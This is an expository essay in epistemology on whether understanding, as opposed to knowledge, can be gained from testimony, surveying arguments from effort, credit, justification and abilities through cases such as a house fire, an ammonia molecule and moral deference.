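# Can understanding be acquired from testimony and from sources of mixed reliability?

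## What is the dispute over testimony and understanding?

Philosophers use "testimony" to mean anything said or written that someone may learn from. A friend's report of when the next train leaves is testimony, and so is a chemistry textbook. Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge, mostly agree that a hearer can come to know something on a speaker's word, but many deny that a hearer can come to understand something that way.

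A house fire is the usual example. Faulty wiring has burned down a family's house. The father understands why it burned down, and when his young son asks, he tells him. The boy believes his father, who is right and has good grounds, so the boy now seems to know why the house burned down. But he has no idea how faulty wiring might start a fire, so he does not seem to understand why it burned down. Duncan Pritchard discussed fires of this kind in *Knowledge, Understanding and Epistemic Value* (2009), and gave the version with the child a year later in a book with Alan Millar and Adrian Haddock. Others have taken the case to show that testimony can never supply understanding, though Pritchard was not arguing for that there. In *Testifying Understanding*, Boyd (2017) quotes the case as a good illustration of their worry before arguing against them.

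### Knowledge, understanding and grasping

The boy knows that faulty wiring burned the house down. This is propositional knowledge, which is knowledge that something is so. Such knowledge can be easy to acquire, and a person can have one piece of it without knowing related facts. For example, someone who looks out of the window knows that it is raining, but may know nothing about what causes rain or when it will stop.

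He lacks understanding-why, also called explanatory understanding, which is grasping why something is so and not only that it is so. Philosophers also discuss objectual understanding, the understanding of a whole subject, such as photosynthesis or the French Revolution. The line between the two is not sharp. In *Understanding and Testimony*, Hazlett gives the example of the Comanche, who once dominated the Great Plains. Hazlett finds it hard to imagine someone claiming to understand their dominance while admitting to not understanding why it came about, or the reverse. Still, the two kinds differ in scale, since a subject has many parts that depend on one another, and someone can understand most of them and be wrong about a few.

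Both kinds of understanding seem to require grasping, which means seeing, or being able to use, the connections between pieces of information. In Boyd's baseball example, there are two outs and a runner on third base, and the pitcher deliberately walks a strong batter, throwing four bad balls so that the batter goes to first base for free. An experienced fan knows that this batter hits well, that the next one hits poorly, and that the walk takes away the strong batter's chance to drive in a run. The fan also sees how these facts are connected, so the pitcher's choice makes sense to the fan but baffles a newcomer.

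"Grasping" is a metaphor, and philosophers have not agreed on what it stands for. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* adopts a rough division from Christoph Kelp. "Manipulationists" take grasping to be an ability to work with a mental picture of the matter, for instance to infer what would have happened if one part had been different. "Explanationists" think understanding depends instead on knowing or evaluating explanations, and some of them would drop the metaphor. If grasping is only further knowledge, a speaker should be able to supply it through testimony by saying more, but it is less clear that saying more will help if grasping is an ability (Alison Hills includes the ability to explain the matter in one's own words).

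Grasping something is also different from feeling that one has grasped it. Conspiracy theorists, for example, often have that feeling without understanding. Henk de Regt, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) credits with reviving the topic in the philosophy of science, held that the "aha" feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding.

### How testimony gives knowledge

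Philosophers disagree about what entitles a hearer to believe a speaker, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* sorts them into three groups. Reductionists, whose view goes back to David Hume, hold that the hearer needs positive reasons to think the speaker reliable, and that these reasons must not rest on testimony. Some require reasons to trust testimony in general, others reasons to trust this speaker on this occasion. Non-reductionists, who follow Thomas Reid, hold that the hearer is entitled to believe what people say unless she has good reason for doubt. One objection to reductionism is that a three-year-old seems justified in believing her parents, though she has had no chance to check their record. Critics of non-reductionism point out that a reader seems gullible if she believes an anonymous blogger merely because she has no reason not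 to. Hybrid views place conditions on both hearer and speaker. On Jennifer Lackey's view, the hearer needs some reason for trust, though not a very strong one, and the speaker must in fact be reliable.

None of these positions settles whether testimony can supply understanding, since all their defenders accept that it supplies knowledge. The differences between them matter more when some of the available speakers are wrong, because a reader with a presumptive right to believe any book without obvious faults is in a very different situation from one who must first have grounds for trusting it.

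Testimony transmits knowledge or understanding when the hearer gains from the telling the same knowledge or understanding that the speaker has, and generates it when the hearer gains knowledge or understanding that the speaker lacks. Lackey argues that testimony can generate knowledge, and her best-known case is a creationist schoolteacher. The teacher has read the textbooks and tells her class that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*, but her religious commitments keep her from believing it. Knowledge requires belief, so she does not know it, though her pupils, who believe her, apparently do.

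Lackey also describes a case in which the speaker has knowledge but fails to transmit it. Quinn is so infatuated with his friend Kevin that he would believe anything Kevin said, whatever the evidence against it. Kevin tells him, truthfully, that he is moving to Brooklyn. Quinn believes it, but a belief held with so little regard for evidence does not seem to be knowledge. So testimony about even a simple fact gives the hearer knowledge only if the hearer contributes something, and anyone who wants to set understanding apart has to find a contribution that knowledge does not also require.

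### Pessimists and optimists

Pessimists about testimonial understanding hold that testimony cannot transmit understanding in the same sense that it can transmit propositional knowledge. Optimists hold that it can. Hazlett, who formulates pessimism this way, stresses that the claim is comparative. Both sides assume that propositional knowledge somehow passes from speaker to hearer, and they disagree about whether understanding passes in the same way.

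Understanding has to be compared with propositional knowledge in particular, because other kinds of knowledge may also be hard to pass on by testimony. It is not obvious that someone who knows Paris, or knows what tobacco smells like, can give another person that knowledge by talking. If understanding could not be passed on this way, it would be similar to these kinds of knowledge.

Pessimists can accept that lectures and books are useful. Linda Zagzebski wrote in 2008, in a passage that Boyd quotes, "Knowledge can be acquired by testimony, whereas understanding cannot be", but she allowed that a good teacher can sometimes recreate the conditions in which a student comes to understand. Hills drew the same contrast in 2009 when she denied that understanding why something is so could "have the same relationship to testimony as knowing why". On this view, the speaker supplies materials that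 the hearer has to put together. Boyd calls this position Indirectness, the view that testimony can lay the groundwork for understanding but cannot be a direct source of it.

Hazlett regards pessimism as the traditional view. In Plato's *Theaetetus*, jurors who rely on hearsay to reach a true verdict about something only an eyewitness could know lack *episteme*, a Greek word that many scholars now translate as "understanding". Myles Burnyeat, one of those scholars, stated the modern version in 1980, when he wrote that speakers often impart knowledge by expressing it but do not normally impart understanding that way.

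The main optimists are Paulina Sliwa, Kenneth Boyd, Adam Green, Stephen Grimm and Hazlett, most of whom wrote in reply to a pessimist consensus that was then forming. Sliwa thinks understanding requires only propositional knowledge, so there is nothing further that testimony could fail to transmit. Boyd thinks some understanding is easy enough for a hearer to get directly from what a speaker says. In Grimm's everyday example, someone arrives late to a meeting, a colleague asks why, and the answer is "traffic". The colleague now understands why, apparently as directly as a traveller learns the time of a train. Xingming Hu makes the more modest claim that knowing a cause already brings a low degree of understanding, so testimony can transmit at least that much.

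The dispute also matters for ethics. Many people find it odd to settle whether eating meat is wrong by taking another person's word for it. One explanation is that in moral matters people want understanding and not just the right answer, and that testimony cannot give them understanding. If the optimists are right that it can, that explanation must be revised.

### Does the boy know why?

Hazlett doubts that the house fire example shows a difference between knowing why and understanding why. He thinks people may use "knows why" and "understands why" in the same ways in ordinary speech. Someone in the boy's position could naturally say that he knows the wiring was the cause but doesn't really know why the house burned down. He could just as naturally say that he understands the house burned down because of the wiring but doesn't get how the fire started. Both verbs have a thin use, which only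 requires naming the cause, and a thicker use, which requires more.

Hazlett also objects to how philosophers argue from the case. They rely on intuition to judge that the boy does not understand why the house burned, but on a theory to judge that he knows why. According to that theory, knowing why something happened is the same as knowing that it happened because of such-and-such. Hazlett demands that they use intuition for both judgments or theory for both. Hills maintains that most people find it perfectly natural to say that someone knows why but does not understand why. Hazlett answers that it would be interesting to test this.

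The objection is fair, but a pessimist can meet it by giving up the phrase "knows why". Hazlett accepts that a person in the boy's position knows that faulty wiring caused the fire but has no grasp of how it could have done so. That contrast is enough for the pessimist to restate the argument.

A larger weakness is that the hearer is a small child. An adult who knows that a bad connection can overheat and ignite the wood around it might hear the father's answer and understand at once. The boy needs some notion of what wiring is to know that faulty wiring was to blame, so knowledge also depends on the concepts the hearer already has. The case shows that telling can produce knowledge without understanding, but pessimists still need a reason why the adult's understanding, unlike the adult's knowledge, would not count as something the father had passed on.

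### Handing understanding over, and getting it from sources that are partly wrong

Philosophers also disagree about whether understanding can include false beliefs. Most think that understanding why something happened requires the right explanation, so someone who blames an arsonist for a fire caused by faulty wiring does not understand why it happened. Views on understanding a whole subject range widely. Jonathan Kvanvig allows only peripheral beliefs to be false, while Catherine Elgin allows even central ones to be. For example, a seven-year-old who thinks that humans descended from apes still has some grasp of evolution, on her view.

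Philosophers also disagree about whether understanding survives epistemic luck, which occurs when someone's belief is true but, given how they formed it, could easily have been false. Nearly everyone agrees that such luck rules out knowledge. Kvanvig thinks understanding survives it, Pritchard and Hills think understanding survives some forms of it, and Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, argues that understanding is a kind of knowledge and just as vulnerable to it.

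Boyd points out that neither disagreement decides whether testimony can supply understanding. People acquire both knowledge and belief from testimony, although only knowledge has to be true. If understanding tolerates more luck than knowledge does, it should be easier to acquire. This seems right, and it is a reason to separate two questions that are easy to confuse.

One question is whether a speaker can pass understanding on to a hearer at all. It concerns the most favourable case, in which the speaker understands the matter and explains it truthfully to a hearer who trusts the explanation, so truth and luck have little bearing on it. The disagreement is over whether one person's words can bring another to grasp a connection, or whether the hearer has to do that alone.

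The other question is whether anyone can reach understanding from sources that are partly wrong. Truth and luck matter a great deal here, and an answer about the favourable case will not settle it. If the optimists are right that a good explanation can give readers understanding, a bad one may give them misunderstanding just as easily. If the pessimists are right that readers must assemble their own understanding, they still assemble it from what they have read, some of which is false. Either way, readers rely on other people's evidence or expertise for what they believe, which is called epistemic dependence.

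How badly this can go depends partly on source reliability, the share of a source's statements on a given subject that are true, and partly on whether the sources make their mistakes independently. If the boy, now older, asks six neighbours what caused the fire, two might say faulty wiring and four might say lightning. The agreement of the four would be some evidence for lightning if each had watched the fire start, but not if they were all repeating what one of them said the next morning, since they would then provide only one person's testimony. Mistakes that several sources share because they copied one another, or were misled in the same way, are correlated errors, and counting how many sources agree does not protect a learner against them. A person or a language model faces the same difficulty when learning from a corpus, or body of text, that mixes expert, mistaken and invented accounts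 without marking which are which.

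## Does understanding take an effort that a speaker cannot make for the hearer?

Pessimists have to explain why someone who hears an explanation and understands it has not simply received the speaker's understanding. One influential answer appeals to effort. A speaker can investigate a matter and hand over the result, but the hearer has to see how the facts fit together, and nobody else can see it for her. Hazlett turns this thought into an argument with two premises and a conclusion:

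1. Understanding is always an intellectual achievement.
2. Nothing that a hearer gets from testimony is an intellectual achievement.
3. So a hearer cannot get understanding from testimony.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so an optimist has to reject at least one of them. The argument also requires that knowing a fact need not be an achievement, since otherwise testimonial knowledge would be impossible too.

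The usual definition of an achievement is Pritchard's. In a weak sense, any success that is due to ability is an achievement. In a strong sense, the success must also involve overcoming a significant obstacle or exercising "a significant level of ability". Whiting (2012), in *Epistemic Value and Achievement*, agrees with Pritchard that the weak sense is too weak, because picking up a mug of tea is a success due to ability but hardly an achievement. Pritchard holds that understanding why something is so always involves an achievement in the strong sense. Carter and Gordon, in *On Pritchard, Objectual Understanding and the Value Problem*, identify this claim as a key part of his argument that such understanding has a distinctive value that people often wrongly attribute to knowledge.

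In both senses, the success must be mainly the person's own. If a novice hits the target while a skilled archer steadies his arm and corrects his aim, the credit goes mainly to the skilled archer. Pritchard thinks testimonial knowledge can be like this. In an example of Lackey's, Jenny arrives at the station in Chicago and asks the first adult she sees for directions to the Sears Tower. The passer-by knows the area, so Jenny comes to know where the tower is, but mostly thanks to him. If understanding has to be the hearer's own achievement, nobody can acquire it the way Jenny learns where the tower is.

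### Understanding that comes easily

Hazlett objects to the premise that understanding is always an achievement. In his example, someone comes home to find a pillow in tatters and the dog nibbling a scrap of it. She understands at once what happened, though she has overcome no obstacle and hardly had to think. Whiting had already made the same objection, using the example of a gardener who spots slugs on his lettuces and realises why they are failing.

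Pritchard accepts that understanding can come easily, but maintains that the person still uses significant cognitive ability. Whiting replies that if spotting the slugs takes significant ability, almost any success does, and the strong sense of achievement becomes no different from the weak one. If it doesn't, Whiting argues, the gardener understands without achieving anything in the strong sense. Pritchard might say that linking slugs to damaged leaves is an impressive ability that looks trivial only because nearly every adult has it, but the same is true of the ability to pick up a mug.

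The gardener and the dog's owner see the evidence for themselves, so a pessimist could give up the claim about achievement and still doubt that testimony can provide even easy understanding. Whiting therefore changes the example so that the gardener stays indoors and his son tells him that the lettuces are failing because slugs are eating them. The gardener now understands why they are failing, although his son found the evidence and put the facts together. If Pritchard credited this success mainly to the gardener, he would also have to credit Jenny's success mainly to her, which he thinks is implausible.

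According to *Testifying Understanding*, hearing a sentence can be enough for understanding because some connections are so simple that a hearer grasps them just by taking in what the speaker says. Boyd's example is the early video game Pong. Someone with some familiarity with video games understands how to play it after hearing "move the paddle to hit the square". Other connections are easy only for certain people. Someone who knows a lot about baseball, but has never come across the deliberate walk, could understand it from one sentence about strategy. An experienced boxer might learn how to beat a left-handed opponent by hearing that she should counter the left hand instead of the right. In Boyd's phrase, these hearers can "slot in" the new information among connections they already grasp.

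A pessimist can reply that the fan grasped the connections years ago and that the speaker has only added a fact. But knowledge also depends on concepts the hearer already has, and philosophers do not conclude from this that the speaker only helps the hearer towards it. Boyd accepts that this answer to the pessimist has limits. A chapter on quantum mechanics will not give most readers an understanding of it, and for them testimony may provide only the materials for understanding.

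A pessimist could also reply that anything so easily acquired is not really understanding. Boyd answers with an example of Pritchard's own. When Tiger Woods easily sinks a long putt, Pritchard counts it as a strong achievement because it displays great skill. By the same standard, an expert who instantly understands a colleague's remark has achieved something, even though she got it from testimony. Whiting doubts that the hundredth such putt is an achievement for a player who no longer finds it a challenge. But this does not help the pessimist. If easy successes are not achievements and understanding must be an achievement, then physicists will gain less new understanding as they get better at physics, which Boyd finds hard to believe.

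Tying understanding to achievement is appealing partly because it would help explain why understanding is so valuable. Pritchard thinks people would rather achieve a result than merely get it, even if the drawbacks were the same, and that they would be right to. Whiting doubts that this explains the value of understanding, even if coming to understand were always an achievement. Climbing Mount Everest is a great achievement but sitting on the summit is not, and similarly the effort of coming to understand something does not explain the value of understanding it for years afterwards. If Whiting is right, pessimists lose little by giving up the premise.

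### The work of believing someone

The other premise, that nothing gained from testimony is an achievement, suggests that learning from others is effortless. Hazlett describes three tasks that a hearer must perform even to learn just a fact, and any of them can be hard.

A hearer needs the relevant concepts to believe what a speaker says. A physicist might tell her that decoherence prevents anyone from observing a superposition. If she doesn't know what either term means, she can believe that the physicist's sentence is true, but she cannot yet believe what the physicist said. She also has to interpret the speaker, which may require dealing with ambiguity, an unfamiliar dialect or something left unsaid. And she has to judge whether the speaker is likely to be right and sincere. Philosophers agree that this judgment involves some checking but disagree about how much. Robert Audi, whom Boyd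 quotes, compares the hearer's background beliefs to a trap door that stays open unless something triggers it.

Acquiring knowledge from testimony can take more work than acquiring understanding. A juror who has to decide which of two medical experts to believe may struggle for days to learn one fact, while someone who asks why a colleague is late understands as soon as he hears "traffic".

These objections are compatible, even though Whiting denies that the gardener achieves anything by listening to his son and Hazlett says that listening can be an achievement. Each objection targets a general premise, which one exception is enough to refute. The gardener can be an exception to the premise that understanding is always an achievement, and the juror to the premise that testimonial knowledge never is.

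Malfatti (2020), in *Can Testimony Transmit Understanding?*, rejects the argument from effort along with two others. In a passage that Tanigawa (2025) quotes in *Can Understanding Be Transmitted by Testimony?*, she says the argument seems compelling because its examples compare easy knowledge with hard understanding. Directions to a tower are easy to take in, while a physical theory is hard to understand. Comparing the juror with the colleague would suggest the opposite conclusion.

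The examples are not arbitrary, however. In *On Understanding and Testimony*, Malfatti (2019) observes that gaining knowledge from testimony is usually easy and gaining understanding is usually hard. She adds that defenders of the standard view think understanding probably takes a different kind of effort, as well as more of it. The juror works to decide whom to believe, while a physics student works to see how one thing depends on another. A pessimist could therefore set aside the amount of effort and argue that only the student's kind of work can't be done for someone else. But this is no longer the achievement argument, since it would apply equally to understanding that takes no effort.

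### Who deserves the credit?

Whether a speaker has transmitted understanding also depends on how much transmission allows the hearer to contribute. Tanigawa sets out Malfatti's distinction between a strict and a liberal conception of transmission. On the strict conception, the hearer must depend entirely on the speaker, who gets all the credit. On the liberal conception, the testimony must play a "robust and salient causal role" in what the hearer gains, and the speaker and hearer can share the credit.

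Strict transmission would be rare even for knowledge, because hearers have to interpret and assess what they hear. Liberal transmission is common for knowledge, and Malfatti sees no reason why it should be impossible for understanding. Pessimists need a sense of "transmission" that applies to knowledge but not to understanding, and neither conception provides one.

The word "robust" matters because almost anything can help someone understand. Malfatti (2021), in *Do We Deserve Credit for Everything We Understand?*, retells a legend about the young physicist Werner Heisenberg. One night he watched a man appear under a street lamp, vanish into the dark and reappear under the next lamp, and it occurred to him that electrons might really vanish and reappear, as the man only seemed to. The man prompted the idea but deserves no credit for it.

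Malfatti compares other cases to a goal scored from a brilliant pass, for which the scorer and the passer share the credit. In one, Sherlock Holmes investigates the death of a woman in an apartment apparently locked from the inside. He concludes that an escaped orangutan climbed in through the window, strangled her and tried to hide her body in the chimney. Watson follows this theory and sees how it explains the scene. He has not compared it with other explanations, though, and takes Holmes's word that it is the best. Malfatti thinks that Watson understands the woman's death and that Holmes deserves most of the credit.

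Malfatti concedes that Watson had to understand the theory himself, and a pessimist will say that this is the part that matters. Holmes deserves credit for discovering the explanation, but not necessarily for Watson's grasp of it. Her example supports the narrower claim that a person can understand an event through a theory while relying on someone else to defend that theory against its rivals.

### Trust and the "click" of understanding

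Watson's reliance on Holmes is a form of trust, and Malfatti also rejects the argument that the trust involved in passing on knowledge is incompatible with understanding. Cardiff University's *Trust and the epistemic goods* (2025) gives the example of a patient who believes her doctor that vaccines are safe, and in doing so seems to give up trying to see why. The paper answers that trust takes more than one form. To understand how Sparta defeated Athens, a reader has to take Thucydides's history seriously, but this means using it like a new pair of glasses to make sense of the war, not merely believing what it says.

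This is a good reason to think that trust need not stop anyone from thinking. But if people trust differently when they want facts than when they want understanding, pessimists may take that as the asymmetry they claim. In a reply to Malfatti, Gilbertson strengthens an argument that Malfatti rejects. Gilbertson thinks the stronger version avoids Malfatti's objection but still fails, and that if understanding cannot be transmitted, the nature of trust is not the reason. Gilbertson also argues that understanding can be transmitted, but finds something puzzling about how.

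Other pessimists might argue that testimony cannot transmit understanding because understanding requires the feeling that everything has "clicked", and testimony cannot transmit a feeling. Hazlett points out that this does not follow, since testimony transmits knowledge even though it cannot transmit the concepts that knowledge requires. He also doubts that understanding requires the feeling. When a driver whose car lurches and strains suddenly realises, with an "a-ha!", that the parking brake is on, the feeling seems to result from understanding the problem rather than to be part of that understanding. In easy cases, such as the chewed pillow, there may be no such feeling.

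### Being justified by one's own lights

Tanigawa, in slides for a July 2025 talk, accepts that knowledge can be hard and understanding easy, and that understanding is transmitted in the liberal sense. But he thinks the comparative claim survives, because the boy in the house fire case still knows that the wiring was to blame without understanding why the house burned down. This difference needs another explanation if effort does not explain it.

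Tanigawa's explanation relies on two kinds of justification. A belief has objective justification if it has a reliable link to the truth. It has subjective justification, a notion he takes from Kvanvig, if the believer holds it on the basis of her own standards for what is true. For example, if someone believes through reliable intuition that it will rain tomorrow, then on Tanigawa's view she knows this but does not understand it, because nothing justifies the belief to her. He argues that knowledge requires objective justification, that understanding requires subjective justification, and that testimony cannot transmit the subjective kind in the way that it transmits the objective kind. The father's belief has both kinds, but only the objective justification passes to his son, because the boy lacks the background knowledge and abilities that the subjective justification depends on.

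An obvious objection is that the boy may well be justified by his own standards, because he thinks his father knows what happened and considers that an excellent reason to believe him. Tanigawa agrees, but denies that this is transmission, because the boy's reason is not one of his father's. That reply does not explain why the boy fails to understand. If he lacked only subjective justification, trusting his father would have supplied it, whether or not it was transmitted, and he would understand why the house burned down. Tanigawa could say that the boy needs his own justification for thinking that faulty wiring can start fires. But trusting his father could supply that too, unless it means seeing how the wiring starts a fire, which is what other philosophers call grasping.

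The father might also give his reasons and explain how a bad connection overheats. Tanigawa says this would be indirect transmission at best, because its success depends on what the hearer already knows and can do. By contrast, he says objective justification passes unconditionally as long as the testimonial exchange succeeds. But an exchange succeeds only if the hearer does his part. In Lackey's example, the infatuated Quinn would have believed anything his friend said, so he seems to gain no knowledge when the friend tells him the truth. Tanigawa also requires the son to accept the testimony "in an appropriate way". If accepting it that way counts as part of a successful exchange of knowledge, a pessimist needs a reason not to count grasping as part of a successful exchange of understanding.

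Hazlett's account of testimonial exchanges leaves this question open. A hearer who gains something by testimony would give it up if the speaker turned out not to be credible, may refer anyone who challenges it to the speaker, and may blame the speaker if it is wrong. Hazlett thinks understanding sometimes meets all three conditions, and Watson's seems to. He would drop the orangutan theory if he learned that Holmes was a fraud, and he would send a sceptical policeman to Holmes to hear why the other explanations fail. Tanigawa can reply that Watson sees for himself how the theory fits the scene, and that this part did not come from trusting Holmes. That seems right, but it makes Watson's understanding a mixture of what he sees for himself and what he takes on trust.

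Tanigawa's view of knowledge is also disputable. Many epistemologists would deny that a person knows it will rain if she has no reason to trust her intuition. And if reductionists are right that hearers need positive reasons for trust, testimonial knowledge also requires some justification from the hearer's own perspective. Tanigawa answers that only a more valuable kind of knowledge requires such justification, but a reductionist has no reason to accept this.

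## Does understanding consist of abilities that cannot be told?

A pessimist can give up the claim that understanding takes effort and still hold that it consists of abilities. The boy in the house fire case can repeat that faulty wiring was to blame, but he could not say whether a frayed lamp cord might be dangerous too. In *Moral Testimony*, Hills (2013) lists six things that people can do if they understand why something is so. In a 2016 paper, she calls the set "cognitive control". On her view, grasping a connection means having it under one's control and being able to use it at will.

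A chemistry example from Morita (2024), in *Irreducibility of Understanding-Why to Knowledge of Cause*, can illustrate all six. An ammonia molecule has one nitrogen atom and three hydrogen atoms, which form a low pyramid. Ammonia is polar, meaning that one side of the molecule is slightly negative and the other slightly positive. This is because nitrogen attracts electrons more strongly than hydrogen does, and in a pyramid the three pulls do not cancel out. In a flat triangle with the nitrogen at the centre, they would. Someone who understands why ammonia is polar believes that it is polar and that the shape is the reason, and in suitable circumstances she can:

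1. follow someone else's explanation of why ammonia is polar;
2. explain it in her own words;
3. conclude from the shape of the ammonia molecule that ammonia is polar;
4. conclude from the bent shape of the water molecule that water is polar;
5. give the right explanation, the pyramid shape, when she hears that ammonia is polar;
6. give the right explanation, the bent shape, when she hears that water is polar.

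In Morita's example, a pupil named Alice reads in a textbook that the shape of the ammonia molecule makes it polar. Her teacher recommended the book and it has good reviews online, so she has good reason to believe it, and she now knows the cause. But when she learns that a water molecule is bent, she has no idea whether water is polar. Morita concludes that Alice does not understand why ammonia is polar.

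The fourth and sixth abilities matter most here. Morita doubts that Alice has even the third, because Alice took the connection from the book and did not infer it. But anyone who remembers that the shape makes ammonia polar can get from one half of that sentence to the other and put it in different words, so only a new case can show what Alice lacks.

The argument against testimony has two premises. The first is that understanding consists at least partly of abilities like these. The second is that a speaker cannot give a hearer an ability by telling her something, as when someone tries to explain how to ride a bicycle. So a speaker cannot give a hearer understanding this way. Hazlett points out that the first premise needs "consists of" and not just "requires", because testimony can transmit knowledge without transmitting the concepts that knowledge requires. Hills herself puts the second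 premise cautiously. She compares understanding to know-how, which testimony "usually" does not transmit, and says that people develop the relevant abilities through practice.

### Why the argument began with morality

Hills first used the argument to explain why people are uneasy about moral testimony. In her 2009 example, Eleanor has always enjoyed eating meat but begins to wonder whether it is wrong. She asks a friend she knows to be reliable, who says that it is, and Eleanor believes her without thinking further. Nobody would mind if Eleanor took her friend's word on whether animals can suffer, so it is puzzling that gaining moral knowledge in the same way should be wrong. Hills answers that Eleanor has not gained the ability to judge other cases, and that she cannot act for the reasons that make her action right. Kant compared a shopkeeper who gives correct change out of duty with one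 who does so out of self-interest. Hills adds a third, who gives correct change only because someone told him it was right. He does the right thing and may mean well, but he does not act for the reasons that make it right.

Sliwa (2012), in *In defense of moral testimony*, replies that people take each other's word on moral questions all the time. A journalist who is leaving for a dangerous region might ask a friend whether it would be wrong to hide this from her family, and nobody would find that disturbing. Sliwa thinks the disturbing cases are disturbing for other reasons. A man who phones a friend to ask whether he should ruin his suit to save a drowning child should not need to ask. Eleanor's question is so controversial that another sensible friend might have told her the opposite. In other cases, people ask for advice only to have someone to blame. Sliwa also doubts that the abilities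 cannot be acquired from testimony. A speaker who says that an action is wrong because it is cruel has told the hearer why it is wrong. And people may learn to recognise unfairness much as junior doctors learn to read X-rays, partly by asking someone with more experience.

Sliwa's explanation fits Eleanor's case well, but it leaves something out. As Hills observes, people who hesitate to defer on a moral question worry that the other person may be wrong, but they also think that they should work it out for themselves, even though their own judgment may be no more reliable. Hills accepts that children, and adults with good reason to distrust their own judgment, may simply defer. In *Moral testimony*, Hills (2019) also distinguishes transmission, which gives a learner second-hand knowledge, from "propagation", a way of teaching that gives first-hand knowledge. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative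 Testimony* defends the related idea that a cooperative exchange can give moral understanding where deference does not. McShane (2019) argues in *Against epistemic pessimism about moral testimony* that moral testimony passes on justification in the same way as any other testimony, but this does not affect Hills's argument, because she agrees that Eleanor can gain moral knowledge. Dishaw (2024) raises a more serious difficulty in *The Object of Moral Understanding*, with the example of a hedge fund manager who can explain perfectly well why it would be wrong to raise the price of a vital medicine out of patients' reach, but who does not see this as a reason not to do it. If the manager's moral understanding is deficient, as Dishaw argues, then moral understanding involves more than the six abilities.

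### Supplying the abilities by saying more

Sliwa's own view of understanding suggests a reply to the general argument. In a later paper (2015), she argues that the father in the house fire case understands better than his child because he knows more about why the house burned down. Amber Riaz similarly describes full understanding as "hyper-knowledge", which includes knowing why something is so, why slightly different things are so, and why the differences matter. On this view, Alice's textbook contained too little information, and telling her about electrons and cancelling pulls would fix that.

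Hills offers a counterexample. Someone could learn from a book that Tibbles is a cat and a mammal, and that Tibbles is a mammal because she is a cat, and still be unable to draw the connection themselves. Alice's case seems to support Hills. If a speaker tells Alice that water is polar too, she has one more fact but will be just as lost with the next molecule. Telling her the general rule that a molecule is polar when the pulls on its electrons do not cancel out would help more, but she would still have to apply it.

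This point is easily overstated, because knowing something requires being able to infer its obvious consequences, as Hazlett notes. If someone believed that Tibbles was a cat but could not infer from "all cats are mammals" that Tibbles was a mammal, it would be doubtful whether she knew that all cats are mammals. So if Alice knows the rule at all, she can use it in the easy cases. But a pupil could know the rule and still miss its less obvious consequences. To apply it to water, for example, she has to picture a bent molecule and see that its two pulls partly add up.

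### The abilities that knowledge already needs

Another reply accepts that understanding involves abilities but points out that knowledge does too. Sullivan (2018), in *Understanding: not know-how*, starts from virtue epistemology, which treats knowledge as true belief that a person reaches through her own ability. She distinguishes three kinds of ability. Some operate without deliberation, such as the ability to see that a traffic light is red or to take in the meaning of a sentence. Others involve judgment, such as a detective's ability to tell trustworthy from untrustworthy informants. The third kind is bodily, such as the ability to centre clay on a potter's wheel. A beginner can watch any number of videos about centring and still fail at the next class, because she has never felt the clay in her hands.

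Ordinary knowledge depends on the first two kinds, and Sullivan argues that Hills's six abilities are of these kinds too. Following an explanation requires much the same grasp of language as following any other testimony. Drawing a conclusion about ammonia from its shape is a judgment, like the detective's conclusion that an informant is honest. This weakens the main reason for thinking that testimony can't transmit the abilities, though it doesn't show that testimony can. People fail to learn cycling from a lecture because cycling is a bodily skill, so their failure is little evidence about whether they can learn chemistry from one.

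Sullivan's treatment of the fourth ability is more controversial. In her version of the house fire, old nine-volt batteries sparked and set their box on fire, and the homeowner tells his young daughter that batteries were the cause. Sullivan reasons that people who know something would also have got it right if conditions had been slightly different. So someone who can conclude that the nine-volt batteries started the fire could also conclude that AA batteries, which are less prone to sparking, would not have done so. On this account, knowing the cause requires being able to handle similar cases.

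Xingming Hu argues for a similar conclusion in a different way. His daughter pushes a toy car and believes that it is moving because she pushed it. Hu thinks that if she has no idea what would have happened had she not pushed it, she does not know that her push made the car move. More generally, he thinks that to know what caused something, a person has to be able to rule out other possible causes. The girl must be able to rule out, for instance, that the car is moving because she named her dog Mia. If she can, she can also say that the car would still have moved if the dog had had another name. So anyone who knows a cause can already answer some "what if?" questions, which pessimists thought only understanding made possible.

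### Abilities used and abilities gained

Morita thinks both replies confuse the abilities a person uses to come to know something with the abilities she gains in coming to understand it. The good deal of judgment Alice used in deciding to trust the textbook makes her belief knowledge, but it does not help her understand the water molecule. Similarly, in Sullivan's fire example, the daughter knows that batteries were the cause if she is right to trust the person who told her, but she does not learn from this how a different battery would have behaved.

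Morita argues against Hu that people can often answer simple "what if?" questions before they know the cause. Someone who has no idea what caused a car crash near the station can still be sure that it would have happened even if her cat had not been sitting on her keyboard. Hu's daughter can rule out the dog's name in the same way. She has to understand what a cause is before she can know that her push was one, and that understanding is enough to answer the questions Hu has in mind.

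It is not enough for harder questions, such as whether ammonia would be polar if its molecule were a flat triangle. In Morita's example, Alice cannot answer this, but her classmate Bob can, although both have read the same textbook and have the same background knowledge. Both know that the shape makes ammonia polar, but only Bob understands why it does. Hu could accept this, since he never claimed that knowing a cause was enough for sophisticated understanding. Sullivan could accept much of it too, because her main conclusion is that the abilities are the same kind as those behind ordinary knowledge, and Morita allows that they may be.

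The line between using an ability and gaining one is less clear than Morita's argument requires. In another of Morita's examples, strange text appears on a computer screen, and the owner suspects either a broken keyboard or a cat walking across it. Once an expert tells him that the keyboard is broken, the owner can say that the text would have appeared even without the cat, which he could not have said before. Morita attributes this to a general ability to reason about causes, which the owner had all along. But Bob presumably had a general ability to reason about shapes and forces before he opened the textbook, and the textbook gave him something to apply it to. Morita concedes that Bob's abilities must already have differed from Alice's, but does not say which ability made the difference.

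Bob is also a problem for pessimism, because he gained his new abilities by reading a textbook, which is testimony. The example of Alice and Bob supports Morita's claim that understanding why something is so amounts to more than knowing its cause. But even if understanding is more than knowledge, people could still get it from being told.

### Effects of understanding, and abilities that come from words

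Hazlett rejects the premise that understanding consists of abilities, because he thinks the abilities are effects of understanding. Because someone understands why the climate is changing, she can explain it, predict what a policy would do, and say what would have happened if people had burned less coal and oil. One objection is that students often come to understand something by trying to explain it. Hazlett compares this to groping for a light switch in a dark hotel room. Once the guest finds the switch, she knows where it is, and that knowledge enables her to find it again. Similarly, a student can come to understand something by stumbling through an explanation, and that understanding then enables her to explain it.

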